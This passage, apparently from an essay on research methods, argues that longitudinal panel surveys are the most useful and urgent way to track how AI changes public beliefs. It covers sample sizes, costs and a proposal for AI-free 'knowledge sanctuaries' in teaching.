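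Of these measures, only panels can show how beliefs change across the whole public, including people who never use AI. They also need fewer participants than separate surveys, because researchers can adjust for each person's earlier answers. If answers in two rounds correlate at 0.7, the required number falls by about half (0.7² = 0.49), from 39,000 in each group to about 20,000. Paying 40,000 people $10 for each of four surveys a year would cost $1.6 million, plus recruitment and staff.

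Existing panels, such as Pew's, include some of the right questions but are usually much smaller, and they will have fewer non-users to survey as AI spreads. Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to think for themselves, and these could provide another comparison group. For example, history departments could take turns, in random order, teaching students to judge sources without AI for a term. Researchers could then test whether those students were better at spotting a slanted account.

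Panels are also the most urgent of these measures, because researchers can test an archived model years from now but can't go back to survey what people believed in 2026.
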